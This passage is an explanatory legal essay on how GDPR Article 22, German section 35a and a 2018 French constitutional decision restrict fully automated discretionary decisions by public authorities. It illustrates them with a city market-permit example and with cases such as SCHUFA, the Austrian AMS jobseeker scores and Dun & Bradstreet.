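# Legal Bars on Fully Automated Discretionary Decisions by Public Authorities

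## The three rules and the terms they use

European law limits when a public authority may leave a decision about a person entirely to software. For example, a city might run a weekly market with sixty pitches. About ninety traders apply each year, and two officials read the applications. The city wants software to read them instead and send each trader a permit or a refusal, with no official taking part. It must first comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the European Union. A German city must also comply with section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz) or the matching provision of its state. A French city must also comply with a June 2018 decision by France's constitutional court on algorithms that revise their own rules. The three rules bar different things, so a system that is lawful under one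 can be unlawful under another.

### What the city decides, and with what software

An administrative act is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case. The trader's permit is an administrative act, as are a letter refusing a permit and a tax assessment. The city's general market regulations are not, because they bind every trader.

Parts of the decision leave the city no choice. If the regulations require liability insurance, the city must refuse a trader who has none. But if ninety traders meet every condition and there are only sixty pitches, the city has to choose among them. It might prefer long-standing traders, aim for a good mix of goods, or draw lots, and each of these could be lawful. This is discretion (Ermessen), the authority's freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes once the legal conditions are met.

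German lawyers distinguish discretion from the margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum), which is the authority's freedom to judge whether a vague legal condition is met. Courts can review that judgment only in part. The standard example is the marking of a state examination. A court will check that the examiners followed the procedure and had the facts right, but it will not mark the paper again. Vague wording alone does not create such a margin. If the regulations exclude "unreliable" traders, a German court will normally decide for itself whether a given trader was unreliable.

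An algorithm is a finite series of precise operations, and Basdevant and Mignard (2018) point out that a cooking recipe fits this definition. The legal question is where the operations come from and whether they can change.

- A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as "refuse if there is no insurance certificate on file".
- A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. The city might train one on ten years of old applications, and it would then rank new traders by their resemblance to those whom officials admitted in the past, although nobody ever wrote down the ranking rule.
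- A fixed model is a learned model whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay the same while it is in use, for example a ranking model that the city tests in December and runs unaltered through January.
- A self-revising algorithm can itself change the rules it applies. A ranking model that retrains every night on the day's complaints would be one.

In *Germany*, a survey of that country's law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) describe the algorithms that German authorities use for decisions as primarily deterministic, meaning that an official can trace their steps and predict their results.

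### What each rule turns on

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A city issuing permits can realistically rely only on an authorising law.

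Article 22 applies when no human takes a meaningful part in a decision, regardless of how hard the decision is or whether the software is a learned model or a list of conditions. A refusal for lack of insurance and a ranking of ninety traders are both fully automated decisions if no human took a meaningful part in them. Courts decide how much an official has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

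Whether section 35a permits full automation depends on the law the authority is applying. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The federal wording in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the act, is identical to the state wording in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW*, so a city in North Rhine-Westphalia faces the same test as a federal agency. Under that test, the insurance check could run without an official if a legal provision permitted it, but an official would still have to choose among the ninety qualified traders. The type of software is again irrelevant. However, section 35a is an ordinary provision in a general act, so a more specific statute can depart from it.

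The French rule comes from the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes before they take effect, upheld a statute that lets authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. However, it held that a self-revising algorithm may not be the sole basis of such a decision unless the controller, here the city, controls and validates the changes. It reasoned that the controller must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

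The French rule allows authorities to automate discretion. The senators who challenged the statute had argued that an authority relying on an algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected this argument because the statute merely let an authority make that assessment by algorithm, following rules and criteria that the controller had defined in advance. So a French city could in principle let software choose among the ninety traders, if it had first settled how many points to give for long standing and for an unusual range of goods. The city would be exercising its discretion beforehand and in general terms. Section 35a would bar a German city from doing this, even if every trader could read and check the points system.

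All three rules concern decisions that a machine makes alone, so none of them applies if a city keeps a real human decision-maker. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German law raises no strong barriers to software that only prepares or suggests a decision, and that authorities already use such software in many fields but have barely used full automation. They also warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept whatever the software recommends.

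The table takes each rule by itself and applies it to four arrangements the city might try.

| Arrangement | Article 22 | Section 35a | French decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule-based system refuses uninsured traders. A law permits automated notices but contains no safeguards. | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| A points system written by officials divides sixty pitches among ninety qualified traders. A law permits automated notices in general terms, with safeguards. | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
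| A learned model checks insurance papers and retrains every night, and nobody reviews the changes. A law permits this, with safeguards. | Lawful if the safeguards are suitable | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Software recommends, and an official with the authority, information and time to disagree decides. | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row holds only if the official really decides. Someone who confirms ninety recommendations in half an hour has probably not done so.

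### From the French act of 1978 to the decision of 2018

The idea of a legal bar on automated decisions began in France in the 1970s, after a news report revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the legislation that followed. A government bill of 1976 provided that no court or administrative decision involving an appraisal of human conduct could rest solely on automated processing. The act of January 1978 extended the bar to private decisions and prohibited courts from using automated personality profiles even as one basis among several. But parliament also narrowed the bar to processing that defined a person's profile or personality.

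The parliamentary report on the bill mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and conceded that human decisions are fallible too. It expressed concern about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. As Djeffal notes, this concern was about the future, and the legislators had no particular system in mind.

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found that less than a handful of countries had adopted anything similar before the EU acted. The European Commission took up the French model in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, with wording very close to the 1978 act, and gave two reasons over the next two years. The first was that people can no longer influence a decision if institutions base it on their "data shadow" alone. The second was that an official may attach too much weight to a result with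 an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and so abdicate responsibility. This reason applies just as well to an official who is present and defers to the machine.

Article 15 of the 1995 Directive contained the rule, with added exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. It covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It was also weaker than the French original. Member states had to grant a right, and Bygrave read this as leaving them free to allow automated decisions unless the person objected. He expected the article to matter more for companies than for authorities, at least in countries where administrative law already gave people broad rights of appeal against officials. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that collected the European cases, authorities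 and courts scarcely enforced the rule until the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR came out of a compromise. In 2014 the European Parliament wanted to bar significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated profiling, which would have covered a good deal of decision-support software. The final text says only "solely", but it drops the condition in Article 15 of the Directive that the processing must evaluate personal aspects. This matters for the market, because checking for an insurance certificate involves no such evaluation. Article 15 would hardly have covered that check, but the wording of Article 22 does. Djeffal notes that some commentators would read the old condition back in, which would make Article 22 a rule about profiling rather than a general rule on when automated decisions are admissible. The general reading fits the text better, since the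 legislators had the old words in front of them and left them out.

Section 35a, by contrast, began as a permission in a reform meant to make administration more efficient, and the condition about discretion limits that permission. The German act of 1976 already mentioned administrative acts issued with the help of automatic equipment, but not acts issued by the equipment alone. In 2016 the federal parliament modernised tax procedure so that tax offices could assess routine returns with no official involved, and it added parallel provisions to the general act and the social code to keep the three consistent. Section 35a has been in force since January 2017. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, uses the permission to let public broadcasters issue licence-fee notices automatically, and repeats the condition that there must be no discretion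 and no margin of assessment.

The French decision came last. To adapt French law to the GDPR, parliament amended the act of 1978 and widened the exceptions to its bar, so that authorities could base individual decisions on an algorithm alone if they told the person about the algorithm, kept administrative appeals open and used no sensitive data. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled on the amendment on 12 June 2018, less than three weeks after the GDPR began to apply. France had been the first country to bar administrative decisions of this kind. Forty years later, it gave its authorities general permission to make them, which the court then qualified.

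Article 22 may also change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position, so the 2016 wording still applies.

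### The order of the questions

A trader who receives a refusal from the city's software, or a judge reviewing that refusal, can apply the rules by asking five questions.

1. Did a machine alone decide? If an official took a meaningful part, none of the three rules applies and the remaining questions mostly fall away.
2. Does a law permit the automated decision? Article 22 and section 35a both require one here, and Article 22 also requires safeguards in it.
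3. Does the law leave the authority discretion or a margin of assessment? In Germany either one rules out full automation, unless a more specific statute provides otherwise. In France neither does.
4. Can the authority control the system and explain what it did in this case? A self-revising algorithm is the clearest failure, but a city can also lose track of a system that never changes.
5. Is any human review real? A trader who appeals in France is entitled to a ruling that does not rest exclusively on the algorithm. An official who repeats the software's answer has not given one, and if the same thing happened before the refusal went out, the answer to the first question was wrong as well.

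## Establishing whether a machine alone took the decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading judgment on all three is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute.

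When a city's software sends a trader a refusal, two of these conditions are easily met, because the refusal is plainly a decision and has a legal effect. The requirement that the decision be "solely" automated is harder to apply, because an official has usually done something, and a regulator or court must then decide whether it was enough.

### What counts as a decision and as a significant effect

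The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, partly because recital 71 in the regulation's preamble states that a decision "may include a measure". The recital gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The word therefore covers more than administrative acts. Whether Article 22 covers an authority's other steps, such as picking a household for a benefit inspection or putting a jobseeker in a category, depends on their effect.

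*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. Software that only sets the order in which officials read the ninety applications would probably not affect any trader enough to qualify. It would if the office handed out pitches in that order until they ran out.

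### Why a "right" works as a prohibition

In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle" that applies without a person having to invoke it. The EU's data protection authorities had taken the same view in joint guidelines of 2017. Article 22 is worded as a right not to be subject to certain decisions, which could also be read as allowing an authority to automate until somebody objects. Bygrave understood the 1995 rule that way.

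The CJEU relied on the exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent, which it read as the only cases in which a solely automated decision is allowed. These exceptions would have little purpose if such decisions were lawful until the person affected complained, since an authority would hardly need that person's explicit consent to make one.

Under the CJEU's reading, Article 22 is a prohibition, so the city breaks the law by sending the refusal, and a regulator can step in before any trader complains. A right to object would do little for a trader who does not know that software rejected the application. There is still a reasonable textual argument that Article 22 gives only a right to object. Article 9 of the same regulation says that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited", so the drafters knew how to write a prohibition and chose other words in Article 22. Rijo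 notes that the Commission has since tried to change the CJEU's reading.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely consumers are to repay. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

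The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the lender took the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because the duty to explain falls on whoever takes the automated decision. The lender could not explain it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

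The CJEU held that a credit score of this kind is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court read the concept of a decision as wide enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The CJEU added that treating the score as mere preparation would invite circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

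The CJEU applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation of the score, in which no human took part. It considered the conduct of the bank's loan officer only when assessing the score's effect. As a result, it is no longer enough to show that a human made the final decision, because the outcome depends on how closely the human's decisions follow the score.

It remains unclear how closely a recipient must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. The CJEU did not examine the practice itself or set a threshold. A recipient who follows the score in almost all cases draws strongly on it, but it is uncertain whether one who follows it in seven cases out of ten does.

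### When one authority scores and another decides

On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner extended its lesson to AI systems. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies, because organisations often use such systems to prepare decisions that somebody else then takes. Public authorities also use them this way.

Suppose a state's food inspectorate runs a learned model that scores every trader for the risk of a hygiene violation. It sends the scores to the city, which allocates the pitches. Nobody at the inspectorate looks at individual scores before sending them. Last year the city refused twenty-one of the twenty-two applicants who scored above 80. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the inspectorate takes an automated decision about each of those traders and needs an authorising law for it, even though it has never granted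 or refused a permit. A trader can also ask the inspectorate, which knows how the model works, for meaningful information about its logic.

The ruling probably extends to market permits, although it mentions only contracts and a permit need not involve one. The CJEU based its reasoning on the effect of the score and the danger of circumvention, and Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects of any kind.

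The inspectorate's position therefore depends on how city officials use its scores. If they start inspecting stalls themselves and often disregard the score, the inspectorate is no longer taking automated decisions, even though its software has not changed. So an authority that supplies scores should find out how recipients use them, for instance by asking for the refusal rate at each level of risk.

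The SCHUFA judgment widens the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, but not that of section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, which covers only administrative acts. A risk score is not an administrative act. If a German official signs a refusal based on a score, section 35a probably does not apply, even if the official follows the score closely, but Article 22 may.

### The Austrian jobseeker scores

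The best test of SCHUFA in a public authority comes from Austria. In 2016, the public employment service, the AMS, began developing a statistical model to estimate each jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The 2023 judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the model's inputs, which include age group, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, previous career and the state of the regional labour market. The model did not use information on motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

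The software used the estimate to sort people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. An adviser was then supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker and decide the group. The group affected what help a person could get. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the middle group received intensive support across all services. Those in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training.

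The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority, acting on its own initiative, banned the system from January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it thought that the guidelines could not be enforced from outside and that an adviser might in some cases rely on the score alone.

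The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 concerned only decisions made without any human intervention, and that here the advisers decided. The regulator had argued that advisers with shortened appointments would routinely adopt the score. The court replied that whether the AMS prevented misuse was a separate issue from whether the system was lawful.

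The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned this ruling two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that the score could itself be an automated decision if it was decisive for the group a jobseeker was placed in. This was possible even if the adviser made the final decision, since the lender had made the final decision in SCHUFA as well. The lower court had found that training and instructions kept advisers from accepting the score unquestioned. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that this might show that the allocation did not rest exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else advisers considered and how much weight they gave it.

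The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's AMS ruling goes somewhat further than SCHUFA. SCHUFA involved separate companies, and part of the CJEU's concern was that the company making the decision could not explain the score. The AMS both ran the model and employed the advisers, so that problem did not arise. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof nevertheless applied the same test, reasoning that a purely formal separation between a score and the decision it drives should make no difference. That seems right, because otherwise an authority could avoid Article 22 by keeping the scoring in-house and having an official sign the decision.

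On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time with factual findings. According to PPC Land, it found that an adviser always interviewed the jobseeker first and was authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the score where it was wrong. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS also monitored how often advisers made corrections, so that it could intervene if an adviser accepted every score. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and that Article 22 did not apply. It allowed no ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the regulator could still attempt an extraordinary one.

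By then the system no longer existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system and said one would probably use AI today instead of the earlier regression calculations.

The deletion also limits what the 2025 ruling can prove. Compulsory use never began, and the court found "no indications", as PPC Land quotes it, that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The court based this forecast on how the AMS had set up the system. The ruling is good authority that such an arrangement can be lawful, but weak evidence of how hundreds of busy advisers would have behaved after two years of using the system.

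### What makes human involvement meaningful

The regulators' 2017 guidelines, revised in February 2018, require human involvement to be meaningful and not a token gesture. Rijo explains that Article 22 therefore still applies if the reviewer simply approves whatever the software produces. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Austrian case helps show what these requirements mean in practice.

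Authority is the easiest to arrange and document. An employer can, as the AMS did, state in its instructions that officials may depart from the software. Their authority is stronger if they have a duty to depart from a wrong score and the software cannot undo the correction. It is only formal if they must justify every departure to a superior but never have to justify agreeing with the software.

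To be informed, an official needs more than the score. The AMS advisers received an explanation of why the model had put someone in a group, and each regional office had a person who could check whether a result was plausible. The advisers had also talked to the jobseeker, which gave them information the model lacked. This may matter most, because an official who has only the software's data, and less time to study it, can do little except agree with the result.

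The Austrian litigation is least satisfying on how much time appointments allowed. The regulator raised the shortened appointments in 2020, but the first judgment set the point aside. The later finding that an interview always came first resolves it only in part, since an adviser can still confirm the score after a ten-minute interview. The regulator also cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their own judgment. The court considered the training and monitoring sufficient, but whether such measures work is an empirical question that a court can hardly settle from an authority's instructions.

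Monitoring is the feature other authorities would do best to copy. After SCHUFA, a court will want to know how often the outcome follows the score, and an authority cannot answer unless it has recorded its officials' corrections. A low number of corrections gives a claimant reason to ask whether officials defer to the software, but does not prove that they do, because the software may be good.

### What the official knew about the system

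Article 22 does not apply if an official actually makes the decision. The United Kingdom, which has had its own version of the rule since leaving the EU, has the same limit. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, people affected by significant solely automated decisions can get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them.

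Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English common law can fill part of this gap. The argument rests on a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The order was unlawful because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers' help.

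Huq proposes that when AI materially influences an official's decision, the official must inquire into the system as well as the case. The official needs some reason to think the software is suitable for the decision and reliable enough. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. A learned model's reliability depends on its training data, design and testing. A market official who mostly follows a ranking would therefore need to know, for example, whether anyone had tested the model on applications from newcomers, who may have been rare in the training data.

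The weak point is that courts mainly leave it to the authority to decide what to look into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is sufficient where AI contributes significantly, and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about it central to a rational decision. Courts have held that relevant information matters more the wider the authority's discretion, which supports Huq's view. Still, a claimant would have to show that the official's ignorance made the decision irrational, and few claimants will know enough about the software to do that.

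The duty to inquire and Article 22 can lead to opposite results. An official might study a model's test results, rightly conclude that the model is excellent, and then always follow it. That official may well have satisfied *Tameside*, but under SCHUFA the model's output is now the decision. If another official overrules an untested model on instinct in a third of cases, Article 22 probably does not apply, even though the official had no good reason to trust the model in the other two thirds.

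### Enforcement so far

The largest penalty under Article 22 is the fine on a company, Uber, that the Dutch data protection authority announced in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also attributes the fine to a failure to inform drivers about profiling. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that it is the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law.

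Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed. According to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), no human reviewed the deactivations, so the case does little to clarify what a human has to do for a decision not to count as fully automated.

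SCHUFA is a private company too, as are the respondents in a more recent Austrian case. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the regulator that had banned the AMS system, had to decide on an Article 22 complaint against both a credit agency and an energy supplier. A complainant can therefore bring a complaint against both the body that produces the score and the body that acts on it.

The regulator imposed a ban on the AMS, a public body, instead of a fine, partly because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public authorities, and Germany and Austria have largely ruled such fines out. A ban can do as much damage as a fine. The AMS lost its whole project before it won the case. But a ban applies only to future decisions, so people about whom an authority has already decided have to challenge those decisions in court. An authority that automates too much therefore risks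 losing its system and having some of its decisions overturned, while a company also risks a very large fine.

### A borderline case

In the earlier example, a city has sixty pitches and ninety qualified traders. Suppose it buys a machine-learning model that ranks all ninety. An official receives the ranking with the applications attached, may change any part of it, and spends one afternoon on it. She moves two traders into the top sixty, displacing two others, and signs ninety letters. One of the traders she refused, ranked seventy-fourth, claims that a machine took the decision.

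There is a decision, and it has a legal effect, but the parties will dispute whether it was solely automated. The city will point out that the official had full authority and used it. That is true, and it distinguishes her from someone who signs whatever the software produces. The trader will reply that the software placed thirty people below the line and the official refused twenty-eight of them. This is not far from SCHUFA, where a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

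The figure by itself does not settle whether the machine alone took the decision, because an official who had read every application carefully might also have agreed with the model about most of the thirty. The official here had four hours for ninety applications, an average of less than three minutes each, but she may not have divided the time evenly, and a court should ask how she spent it. Suppose she compared the twenty traders ranked from fifty-one to seventy, telephoned a few of them, and made her two changes there. Suppose also that she never opened the applications ranked below seventy, because nobody that far down had a realistic chance.

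For the traders near the line, her involvement looks meaningful. She had the authority to change the result, gathered information the model lacked, and spent most of her afternoon on those applications. For the trader in seventy-fourth place, she only signed the refusal. Even if she chose to trust the ranking at the bottom of the list, as the city could argue, that was a choice about the software rather than this trader. Article 22 protects each person against a decision about them individually, so whether the machine alone decided can differ between letters in the same batch. The trader in seventy-fourth place should win on this point, which makes the refusal unlawful unless a law authorised the city to leave the decision to the machine.

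## Finding the law that permits an automated decision, and its safeguards

If software alone refused the trader in seventy-fourth place, the city broke the law unless an exception in Article 22(2) of the GDPR applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

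### Why authorities depend on an authorising law

A city that lets flats could use the contract exception for its tenancies, but not for market permits, because it grants or refuses those under its own regulations without making a contract.

Consent must be free, and under recital 43 of the GDPR this is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance between the parties, for example when one is a public authority. A trader who can get a pitch only by agreeing to the software has no real choice. The city could offer a real choice for the insurance check, such as an answer from the software tomorrow or from an official in three weeks. It could hardly do this for the ranking. If five of the ninety traders declined, an official would have to rank them against the other eighty-five, and would end up judging all ninety.

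The remaining basis is an authorising law, and Article 22 does not list the decisions that such a law may automate. A parliament could authorise software to issue parking permits or to withdraw housing benefit, and the same test would apply to both. In the public sector, the article therefore mainly gives the choice to automate to the legislature. An authority cannot automate these decisions on its own initiative, and how much the bar protects people depends on what their legislature is willing to permit.

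In SCHUFA, the CJEU said that a law authorising automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on when processing personal data is lawful.

### How specific the law must be

Article 22 says only that the law must authorise the decision. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly authorised" by law. Under recital 41, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament unless the national constitution requires one, but it should be clear and precise, and people should be able to foresee how it will apply to them.

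At a minimum, the law probably has to mention automated decisions. Every authority already acts under some law that empowers it to decide. If a general power to issue market permits were enough, the exception would cover almost everything authorities do, and the prohibition would hardly restrict them. Permission to "process applications electronically" is also doubtful, because a city does that even when it scans forms for an official to read.

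Beyond this minimum, national laws differ a good deal. Germany's Fiscal Code permits automated decisions only for tax assessments, and only where there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is a framework that needs a further provision of this kind. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR is much broader. It lifts the prohibition for any automated decision necessary to meet a legal obligation or perform a task in the public interest, except decisions based on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. France also has a general permission, subject to the conditions that the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed in 2018.

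A general permission fits the wording of Article 22, but it has two weaknesses. The authority again chooses what to automate, a choice that Article 22 appears to reserve for the legislature. It is also hard to see how one set of safeguards can be "suitable" for every decision a state takes, since wrongly refusing a parking permit does much less harm than wrongly stopping a benefit, which can leave someone homeless. The Dutch exclusion of profiling partly answers both objections, because it prevents authorities from relying on the general permission to use software that judges people. A general permission therefore looks reasonably safe for the insurance check and much less safe for a learned model that ranks traders. The CJEU has not yet made this distinction.

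### Which safeguards attach to which exception

Article 22(3) applies only to decisions based on a contract or on consent. It requires that the person at least be able to obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision instead, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" but leaves the legislature to work out what they are.

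| Safeguard | Contract | Authorising law | Explicit consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, stating a view, contesting the decision | Article 22(3) | Whatever the law provides; the CJEU expects all three | Article 22(3) |
| Limits on sensitive data | Article 22(4) | Article 22(4) | Article 22(4) |
| Meaningful information about the logic | Article 15(1)(h) | Article 15(1)(h) | Article 15(1)(h) |

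Read literally, Article 22 guarantees less to someone refused a public benefit than to someone refused a bank loan. The drafters may have assumed that administrative law already provides hearings and appeals. In SCHUFA, the CJEU largely closed this gap. Relying on recital 71, it held that an authorising law must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. It also expects the law to oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. This is a lot to derive from a recital, which is not binding on its own, but a national legislature would be unwise to ignore the ruling.

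Ordinary administrative appeals do not always provide these rights. North Rhine-Westphalia has abolished the internal objection procedure for most decisions, so a trader there normally has to sue. A judge can hear the trader's view and annul the refusal, but Article 22(3) refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", and a judge does not act for the city. An authorising law for a city in that state should therefore let the trader obtain a new decision from an official.

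German taxpayers can state their view before the assessment. Tax returns have a free-text field, and if a taxpayer uses it to explain something unusual, an official has to look at that part of the return. A right to state one's view only after the decision is worth less when applicants compete. By the time an official agrees that the trader in seventy-fourth place deserved a pitch, the city may have given away all sixty. To prevent this, the city would have to hold a few pitches back or delay the permits until the period for complaints has passed.

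### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) applies whichever exception the authority uses. It prohibits fully automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and trade union membership. An authority can make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it needs suitable safeguards. So if the software takes account of a trader's disability when assigning pitches near the entrance, a law authorising automated permits must also permit that use of health data and be proportionate to its aim.

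The prohibition can also cover data that only imply a sensitive fact. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests by Lithuanian officials, the CJEU held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, as when a spouse's name reveals a person's sexual orientation. Similarly, an application to sell kosher bread might suggest the trader's religion. It is uncertain how far courts will apply this reasoning to software that isn't meant to identify anyone's religion. The question is harder for a learned model, because it may use such a clue even if nobody designed it to.

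### What the authority has to explain

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances too weak. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the assessment. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had already disclosed enough. The Vienna administrative court then asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose.

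The CJEU held that a controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

In the market example, such an explanation might be that the trader would have ranked fifty-eighth with two more years of trading. She could use it to check whether the city had counted her years correctly, but not to judge whether years of trading deserved so much weight or whether another factor had hurt her more. If a model uses forty inputs, the city can choose among many true explanations of this kind, and it has an incentive to pick a harmless one. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied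 should prevent this if courts do not treat one such explanation as a complete answer.

The court justified the right to an explanation by the need to exercise the rights in Article 22(3). An authority relying on an authorising law should owe the same explanation, even though that paragraph does not mention such laws. Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions under Article 22 without distinguishing between the exceptions, and under SCHUFA an authorising law has to provide the rights in Article 22(3).

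Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that a controller who objects on this ground must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot settle the outcome in advance, so the CJEU found an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret incompatible with the GDPR.

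The ruling affects how authorities buy software. Suppose the purchase contract lets the city's supplier keep the model's weightings confidential. As the controller, the city owes the trader the explanation and cannot simply refer them to the supplier. It needs a contractual right to obtain the information and pass it on to a regulator or judge. Without that right, it may be unable to use the software lawfully.

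### What the AI Act adds

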